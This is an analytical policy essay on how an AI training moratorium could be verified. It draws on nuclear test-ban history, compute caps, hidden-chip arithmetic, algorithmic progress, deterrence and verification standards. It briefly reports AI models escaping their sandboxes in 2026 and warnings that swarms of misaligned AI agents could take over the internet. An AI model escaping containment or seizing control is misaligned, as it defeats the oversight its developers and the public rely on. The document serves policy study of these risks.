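The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Article IV provides for a global monitoring system, consultations, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures, and requires this regime to be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters into force. The negotiators thus did not want to bind states to a ban that nobody could check.

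The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by the end of July 1996, before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and before its monitoring system was ready. A preparatory commission then built most of the planned 321 monitoring stations while the treaty awaited ratification, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

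The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have refused. Doubts about detecting small tests contributed to the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999. The detection network has improved greatly since then, but there is still no binding ban. The five recognized nuclear powers might never have stopped testing if they had waited for the treaty to take effect.

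Even so, the missing parts of the regime matter, because parties cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* notes that US officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020 and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Without agreed inspections, such an accusation is hard to settle and can undermine decades of restraint.

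The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, agreeing not to test weapons underground above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976. Neither ratified it at the time, but both said they would observe the limit. Each relied mainly on its own seismic measurements, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because shock waves travel differently through the rock at the Soviet test site than in Nevada.

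In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. This sequence fits the case for building the tools first, because the United States had insisted on better verification before accepting a binding limit. The experiment also shows that rivals can test inspection equipment on each other's territory before either is bound. AI rivals could begin with a joint trial at one data center on each side.

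For the 14 years before ratification, however, the two countries said they were keeping to the limit without that verification. This was possible partly because a limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, let them continue most of their testing. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict today's AI developers far more, so the threshold treaty is better evidence for modest limits than for a halt.

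The Quincy Institute says the United States and Russia kept to the limits of New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, even after verification was suspended. But by then they had already inspected each other for years, and satellites could still watch missile silos.

### Restraint while the tools are being built

Waiting for verification allows models to become more capable and gives governments time to hide chips. Amodei himself wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, while Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious work to develop tools for verifying data centers. If both estimates are right, the tools could arrive years too late to help prevent such a takeover.

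The Korea Times commentary *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls for an immediate slowdown, before verification is in place, to allow time for building verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. It puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so the two countries could slow most frontier AI development without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

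Supporters of preparing first can reply that the work could be done in parallel. A letter published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026) asks AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and to let third parties verify it. Governments could also register chips and run joint trials of inspection equipment while companies took longer to test each new model.

This reply deals better with hidden hardware than with growing capability. An early chip register would leave inspectors fewer machines to trace later. Voluntary delays would help less with capability, because companies and governments that fear being cheated will accept only short ones. If dangerous models are a year away, a few six-week delays will not provide the several years that verification may need.

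A government that wanted to keep training could also use preparation as an excuse, by calling every new tool immature. The parties could make this harder by agreeing in advance on what the tools must detect, who will test them and when a decision is due. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter contains no such test or deadline, which probably helped it attract people who disagree about whether to slow down at all.

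## The case for allowing only as much training as monitoring can police

On a third view, readiness is a matter of degree, whereas those who would halt first and those who would prepare first both treat it as a threshold. The parties would cap training compute at a level they could police, raise the cap as inspectors got better at catching violations, and lower it if inspectors fell behind. The moratorium would have no single end date, and a state that wanted to train larger models would have a reason to help the inspectors.

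The nuclear test ban of 1963 exempted underground tests, which were hard to detect. A moratorium can take the opposite approach and permit only what inspectors can check, so that less is allowed when monitoring is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for registering chips in stages, starting with the largest clusters, but their draft takes the stricter approach to how those chips are used.

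### The power-off clause

Article VII of MIRI's draft applies this principle to individual data centers. If the agreement's technical body judges that current methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that a data center's chips are not doing prohibited work, its "AI hardware must be powered off". Inspectors on site, or another approved method, must then keep confirming that the hardware is not running. A data center can therefore be shut down even if its owner has done nothing wrong.

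The draft has a similar rule for chip factories. If inspectors cannot track production, it stops until the technical body approves the tracking. Data centers can also keep operating under restrictions, since the technical body may limit how fast chips calculate, how fast they exchange data, or what numerical precision they use. As checks improved, operators could regain the use of their hardware in steps.

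In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) rely on shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. They argue that shutdown would be dependable because the regime gathers chips into monitored facilities, where an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. But they considered only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

Those obstacles could be large. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, and AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. An owner facing a long shutdown would have strong reasons both to admit inspectors and to ask its government to block the order. The draft appears to let the United States and China do this, because each can veto the technical body's decisions. The clause also has no effect on chips that inspectors do not know about.

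### What hidden chips could train

Two examples show how the size of the cap changes what a cheat could gain. Both use the earlier rough figure of 3.5 x 10^19 useful FLOP per H100 per day, and neither is an estimate of what any state has hidden.

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared and unmonitored. A cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where new training becomes illegal. On the faster assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, it would take 7.3 days and two years.

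The draft's lower ceiling on further training of existing models is easier to break. Sixteen chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days at the faster speed. A violator could therefore download a capable model and improve it beyond the legal limit without owning enough chips to attract an inspector.

The second illustration starts from the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch data, give a figure of 20.2 million chips, which they may not have converted to H100-equivalents.

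Suppose the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents and 1% of it, or 200,000, escapes the inspectors. In 30 days those chips could deliver about 2 x 10^26 FLOP. That is 200 times a cap of 10^24 but only twice a cap of 10^26. Other hidden stocks give these results:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in 30 days | Compared with a 10^24 cap | Compared with a 10^26 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 | equal | 1/100 |
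| 10,000 | 10^25 | 10 times | 1/10 |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 100 times | equal |
| 200,000 | 2 x 10^26 | 200 times | 2 times |

Twenty million H100-equivalents may already be too low a figure for the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again during 2026, from 15 million to 45 million, 1% would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost 5 x 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. But this calculation assumes that all the hidden chips work on one run without losing efficiency. At about one kilowatt per chip, even 200,000 would draw 200 megawatts, so a cheat would probably have to spread them over many sites and would lose some speed.

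A low cap therefore keeps honest developers far from dangerous models but gives a cheat a large relative advantage. Raising the cap shrinks that advantage but lets everyone build more powerful models. One way to compare these advantages is to convert computation into time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, a 200-fold advantage equals nearly five years of algorithmic progress, and a twofold advantage equals about seven and a half months.

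The comparison with a 10^24 FLOP cap exaggerates a cheat's initial gain. Honest parties could keep using models from before the halt, some of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A secret model would have to beat those, as well as anything developers could lawfully build under the cap.

### Two conditions for a policeable limit

Call the cap *C*, and let *D* be the size of the smallest training run that could produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Let *V* be the largest run that a violator could complete before others stopped it. *V* is roughly the number of hidden chips, times 3.5 x 10^19, times the days that pass before other states find the run and end it. A policeable limit has to meet two conditions:

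- *Absolute danger.* Both *C* and *V* must be smaller than *D*, so that neither a lawful run nor a secret one produces a dangerous model.
- *Gain from cheating.* *V* must be no more than *k* times *C*, where *k* is the largest advantage that honest states would tolerate and that penalties could make unattractive to a cheat.

Suppose a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP, a violator could complete a run of 2 x 10^26, and honest states would tolerate a violator having a tenfold advantage in training compute. The cap must then be at least 2 x 10^25 and less than 10^27. If a dangerous run took only 10^26, no cap would work, because the violator could complete one whatever the cap. The honest states would have to find more of the violator's hidden chips or respond sooner.

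The cap also needs a margin for declared data centers. If an operator could exceed the cap tenfold before inspectors noticed, the cap would have to be less than a tenth of *D*, which is 10^26 in this example. Better metering would let the parties raise the cap.

Better searches for hidden chips instead reduce *V*, which lets the parties keep a low cap without giving a cheat a huge advantage. In the example, cutting the hidden stock from 200,000 chips to 10,000 would reduce the lowest workable cap from 2 x 10^25 to 10^24. The idea that better monitoring should permit more training is therefore only partly right, because getting better at finding hidden chips does not justify larger lawful runs unless those runs are also safe.

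The main difficulty is that nobody knows *D*. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the ceilings in four proposals, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. A 2025 plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would both set the ceiling at 10^27 and require a license for runs of 10^25 or more. A secret run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP would be 200 times the lowest of these ceilings and a fifth of the highest.

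Aguirre would also cap computing speed, as would Miotti and colleagues, which gives inspectors more time. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10^19 operations per second, about the theoretical speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's maximum is ten times higher, which cuts the time to nine and a half months. The parties could therefore allow a large total amount of training compute while keeping each cluster too slow to reach it before inspectors noticed. But a speed cap would not slow hidden clusters, and it would be less effective if developers could combine distant clusters efficiently.

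### Why the limit has to fall as algorithms improve

As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. A dangerous model that takes 10^27 FLOP today might take a third of that next year, so *D* falls and a cap that was safe can become unsafe without anyone breaking a rule. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement, a rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of models built between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks too, and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

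Later estimates cover a much wider range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly twofold to sixfold a year, again from a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates about 3.2-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that estimates differ by a factor of ten across sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less computation. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper had few pairs and describes the method as quite unreliable.

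The highest recent estimate comes from MIRI, the institute that drafted the agreement. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measure is close to what a moratorium needs, because it tracks how much compute it takes later developers to match an existing capability. It also includes post-training (the training that follows pre-training), which the 2024 study largely left out. However, developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

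Suppose inspectors today need to find every hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. To guard against the same capability later, they would have to find clusters of these sizes:

| Yearly reduction in computation | Basis | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3,300 | 1,100 |
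| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1,700 | 280 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1,000 | 100 |
| 16-fold | Low end from MIRI | 630 | 39 |
| 60-fold | High end from MIRI | 170 | 3 |

Inspectors might have time to improve their methods at threefold a year, but at 60-fold they would have to go from searching for large buildings to searching for a few chips within two years.

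Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect inspectors could keep monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones as thresholds fell, though at greater cost. They think searches for hidden clusters would fail first, and that detection would weaken sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If they are right, even the slowest rate in the table would push the task past that point within a year.

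Falling thresholds also bring the two conditions into conflict. Better algorithms that are available to everyone do not change the ratio between a secret run and the cap. But the parties have to lower the cap to avoid the absolute danger, which raises the ratio. Suppose they start with a cap of 10^26 FLOP while a violator could complete 2 x 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after three years they would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 x 10^24 to hold capability constant. If the hidden stock had not shrunk, the violator's advantage would have grown from twofold to 54-fold.

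As algorithms improve, the hidden chips eventually become dangerous whatever the cap. If a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP today and a violator can manage 2 x 10^26, the gap closes in about 18 months if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, eight months at tenfold and five months at 60-fold. To prevent this, the parties would have to reduce the hidden stock, or the time a secret run can last, as fast as algorithms improve. If inspectors tracked all new production, it would help that hidden chips age, because a violator could not easily replace them.

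### How far a halt would slow the decline

All these rates describe a period when companies were free to research and train large models, so progress under a moratorium might be slower. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A low cap might therefore slow the progress that makes it necessary to lower the cap. Raising the cap would then have a second drawback, because larger lawful runs could help researchers discover methods that a violator could use on a small cluster.

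*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small clusters also gain less from new algorithms. It estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress may have made training runs of about 10^16 FLOP only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field. Runs of that size are far below any proposed limit, so the study is better evidence that small clusters gain less than it is for any particular rate of progress on clusters of 100 or 1,000 chips.

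The same study attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 scale to a single change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, on which current language models are built. Progress may come in jumps, so a cap that fell by a fixed fraction each year could be too strict for several years and then suddenly too loose. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithm research would miss this source of progress unless it also covered data.

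Progress could also speed up if AI models did more of the research. Tadepalli simulates this with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. These figures probably overstate the danger under a moratorium, because the model leaves out the shortages of computation for training and experiments that a moratorium would impose. But a moratorium would still allow inference, which Tadepalli's automated researchers use.

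### Who would move the limit

The parties would need to notice that algorithms had improved before they could adjust the cap. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test models from the monitored band to see whether developers were getting more capability from the same computation. These tests would miss a method someone had discovered in secret.

The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. After 30 days the change would lapse unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore undo a reduction by withholding approval. Requiring consensus protects the parties against a reckless increase in the limit, but it suits a stable limit better than one that has to fall every year.

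The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap fell on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to leave it unchanged. They would then have to choose a rate, and estimates of the true rate run from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. If they chose threefold and the true rate was tenfold, the cap after two years would be about 11 times too high. If they chose tenfold and the true rate was threefold, the cap would be too low, which would prohibit much safe work and give a cheat a larger advantage.

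Lowering the cap also cannot undo training that developers have already done. If the parties raised the cap to 10^26 FLOP and later found that they could not police runs of that size, they could forbid further runs and switch off the data centers. But the models would still exist, and copies of their weights would be much easier to hide than chips.

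## The case against making verification the test for resuming

Some supporters of a halt would not end it just because monitoring had become good. Others think the major powers can restrain each other without an agreement, and others oppose any halt. These critics raise four objections to the verification test: nobody may ever pass it, it may measure the wrong thing, a monitoring system may itself be dangerous, and states may not need one.

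### A halt that nobody can end

To confirm that a rival is complying, inspectors have to rule out hidden data centers, which no search can do completely. If they visit 50 suspicious buildings and find nothing, someone who wants the halt to continue can still say the chips are in a building they haven't visited. Doubts about detection helped block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the US Senate, and similar doubts would help prolong an AI moratorium.

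Better algorithms could also make the standard harder to meet. Suppose inspectors can find hidden clusters as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents but need to find clusters as small as 5,000. Each year they halve the minimum size they can find, while better algorithms cut the size they need to find by two-thirds. After three years they can find clusters of 1,250 but need to find clusters of about 185. Their methods have improved eightfold, but the shortfall has grown from a factor of two to almost seven.

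Some parties might welcome the delay. A state that was behind could build up its chip industry while the leader was unable to advance, and companies with strong existing models could keep selling them without competition from newer ones. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block training from resuming.

Supporters of the test can reply that the parties should set the standard, the judges and a decision date before the halt begins. That would make it harder to keep demanding more evidence, but it would not stop algorithms from improving faster than inspection methods. Supporters might then argue for continuing the halt because a violator could train a dangerous model in secret. But a halt that nobody can check restrains only the states that obey it, and every extra year gives a violator more time. If inspectors kept falling behind, the parties would have reason to doubt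 both the halt and the plan for ending it.

Other conditions for ending a moratorium are no easier to settle. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would instead require public support and agreement among scientists, but skeptical scientists could withhold agreement as easily as skeptical inspectors could. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports that Dean Ball and others criticized the statement for giving no details of how a moratorium would work. The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed after 34 months with no inspection system in place, so an AI moratorium seems at least as likely to break down early as to become permanent.

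### Monitoring and safety

Suppose the parties let training resume because inspectors could detect every forbidden run. A company could then declare a run of 10^27 FLOP, follow every rule and still produce a model that it cannot control. The inspectors would have confirmed that the run was lawful without preventing the disaster. This worry is more than theoretical, since OpenAI's models escaped from their sandboxes in 2026 even though the company knew what its own chips were doing.

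Baker and colleagues accept that even if a verifier can prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, or scored below a given level on a risk test, someone still has to work out whether that rule reduces the danger. Their report covers how to check compliance with rules but doesn't cover which rules would work.

The best reply is that a safety test needs verification too. If researchers found a reliable but expensive way to make models safe, each government would want to know that its rival was using it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. To check compliance, a verifier has to establish which model, data and code the developer used, and then run the tests on them. Otherwise, a government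 would have to trust its rival's claim that it had released the same model it tested.

The objection therefore shows that verification should not be the only condition for resuming, but it does not show that training could safely resume without verification. MIRI already asks for progress on safety as well in its draft.

### Dangers of the monitoring system

A system that monitors every large data center would give its operators a lot of power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralize information and power. A single breach might reveal many companies' secrets. Stolen training methods could help a violator train a model with fewer chips, and stolen weights would give the thief a finished model.

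Whoever controls equipment that can both monitor and disable chips could also use it to shut down a competitor's data centers for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Better lie detectors might make interviews with staff more useful, but governments could abuse them. Some opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that institutions strong enough to enforce one worldwide would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

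Baker and colleagues propose several guardrails:

- Confidentiality-preserving technology would let a verifier check a claim without exposing the underlying model, data or code.
- Monitoring would cover only large-scale computing and leave smaller users alone.
- The parties would vet network taps and sensors extensively and restrict what these devices can do.
- Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring equipment.

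These guardrails fit a loose cap better than a strict moratorium. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and would also track researchers, so limiting monitoring to large-scale computing would no longer protect small users. Requiring several approvals makes abuse harder, but it also slows the response and may give the violator a vote. A very large cluster could exceed MIRI's ceiling within hours, before most committees could meet.

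Going without verification also has drawbacks. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users along with military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might not need such sweeping bans if sellers could verify how buyers used the chips. A verification system is more dangerous the more it covers and the fewer people control it. Counting chips in large data centers is less intrusive than policing small clusters and the people who write algorithms.

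### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by being able to retaliate, but MAIM relies on acting first.

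Each state would watch its rivals through its own intelligence agencies. If it saw a threatening project, it might first covertly interfere with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks's main example of a project that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

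Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the deterrent threat is realistic because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most AI companies have poor security. Minimal forms of deterrence need no new treaty, since governments already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They also think wary rivals would probably refuse a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. In their view, states should therefore start with deterrence and develop verification from there.

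Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites sabotage against the nuclear programs of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, but North Korea went on to test six weapons.

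Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help even if it doesn't stop a project completely. A rival would have to spend resources on protecting its data centers, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument for using deterrence to slow a race, but a less convincing one for using it in place of a moratorium, whose parties need to stop a forbidden run before it produces a model.

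### Who would do the detecting

MAIM removes the need for an agreed inspectorate, but intelligence agencies would have to do much the same work. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can disrupt it. These two conditions are close to the definition of readiness for a moratorium.

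Spies have one advantage over the inspectors in MIRI's draft, which is that neither the United States nor China could veto the other's espionage.

Intelligence agencies also make mistakes, and under MAIM a mistake could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Inspectors with the same suspicion could ask to visit, while officials under MAIM might order sabotage. Agencies can also miss real progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Spying itself can raise tensions, because an agent who can see how a rival's model works can steal the method.

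Even good intelligence might not show when to act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that rivals will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. MIRI adds that companies automate AI research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, thinks the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also defend leaving the trigger somewhat vague, because rivals may be more cautious if they don't know exactly where it is.

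Mazarr expects the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to reduce this danger through inspections and other transparency measures. States would pressure each other to accept these by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

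Deterrence could also become more dangerous as defenses improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone.

Two RAND proposals need no trigger for resuming training because they give up enforced limits. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs while protecting their societies against AI-enabled threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience and say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI progress.

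Neither plan would stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Mazarr accepts this partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when it becomes dangerous. His plan also includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, which would make it much harder for inspectors to verify a halt if governments later wanted one.

### Arguments against any halt

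In 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, some opponents of a pause argued that it would make AI more dangerous. Alignment researchers learn by testing their methods on real models and correcting what fails, so limiting them to models no stronger than GPT-4 would slow their work. Chips would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would quadruple over a five-year pause, and developers could make a sudden leap in capability when the pause ended. They also expected research to move underground and to countries with weaker safety rules.

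Part of this argument is out of date. Researchers in a halt that began now could study models much stronger than GPT-4, although methods that worked on those models might still fail on their successors. The risk of a sudden leap in capability remains. If passing a verification test ended the halt all at once, developers could immediately use several years of hardware progress. A cap that rose in steps would make that progress available more gradually.

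The American government's objection in 2026 is mainly about rivalry. In September, two days after Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

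Trump acknowledges some risks. In November he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News). A day later, he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no details (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). He also said that the United States was first, China was second and "there really is no third place".

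The United States might lose less of its lead in a slowdown than Trump assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. But the estimate concerns slowdowns. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies could still catch up unless they stopped too.

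Chinese officials have publicly dismissed talk of a slowdown as fear-mongering, but most accounts of their deeper reasons come from Americans. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 said the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

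Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says China sees several AI races and cares most about using AI across its economy. Daniel Remler, who represented the State Department at the 2024 talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in advanced AI as it claims.

The United States has since given China another reason for suspicion. Days before Trump's November speech, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Verification could reassure China that the United States was obeying a limit, but not that the limit was fair to the country behind.

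### Objections to the halt and objections to the exit

An objection is to the exit condition if the objector would accept a halt that ended in some other way, and to the halt itself if not. Trump probably would not accept one, because he wants the United States to stay ahead, and a halt with a fixed end date would also threaten that lead. Beijing would also remain suspicious of American limits if the exit condition changed. Better inspection tools might make a halt less risky for both governments, but they would not give either one a reason to want it.

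Someone who fears a permanent halt might accept a halt with a fixed standard and a deadline. Someone who thinks monitoring measures the wrong thing could support the halt and also ask for evidence of safety. Supporters of MAIM doubt voluntary halts but want many of the same verification tools, so they disagree with advocates of a moratorium mostly about what should come first.

Fear of monitoring belongs partly in both groups. Any verified halt needs some monitoring, but once some large training runs were legal again, inspectors would need more detailed access to tell them from illegal ones. Someone worried mainly about surveillance might therefore tolerate a simple halt but object to the monitoring needed to end it.

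## What standard of verification counts as good enough

No inspection system catches every violation, so states that make verification a condition for resuming training must decide how much doubt to accept. American officials faced the same decision in nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, and their standard changed from one administration to the next.

### Adequate, effective and near-certain verification

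Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter asked for "adequate" verification. According to *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a treaty met this standard if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, and detect it early enough for the United States to respond effectively. Smaller violations might go unnoticed. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that this left the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and the United States would notice anything larger in time to act.

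Officials under President Reagan thought this standard was too lax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), they believed the Soviet Union might break some provisions even if it gained no military advantage, and that the United States could be harmed politically if it did not respond. They adopted a standard of "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations that might need a political response.

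In practice the two standards were close. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, testified on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988 and claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States seeing some sign of it. Later writers usually summarize Nitze's criterion as detecting a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, supported the treaty on similar grounds, telling senators that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times (1988)).

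Some critics wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating at all. As the analyst Amrom Katz put it, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no evidence could refute it. SIPRI points out that evidence can prove a violation but never complete compliance. When a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", Brown said it would depend on "the alternative offered", which in arms control was usually no treaty.

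To see how the standards differ, suppose an AI agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP and models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents within six months, but they rarely find clusters of 1,000. The larger cluster needs nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The smaller cluster passes the cap in 29 days but needs about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

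| Standard | Verdict on this regime |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Passes, if the parties consider 80% high enough and can respond effectively in the three and a half months left |
| Effective, as Reagan's officials defined it | Fails, because a cluster of 1,000 can break the cap unnoticed |
| Effective, in Nitze's sense | Passes, if 80% is high enough and the response deprives the violator of the model |
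| Near-certainty | Fails, as any regime would |

If 10^25 FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model, the larger cluster would need only 29 days, and the regime would fail every standard in the table, even with the same inspectors and equipment.

### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the most visible disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete nuclear test ban was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had offered three visits a year in 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to a chronology in TIME.

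Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again in December 1962. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already cut its request from 12 to 20 inspections a year down to eight to ten. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had mentioned two to four, but the negotiator denied this. In January Khrushchev wrote that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering a small quota only to reach an agreement.

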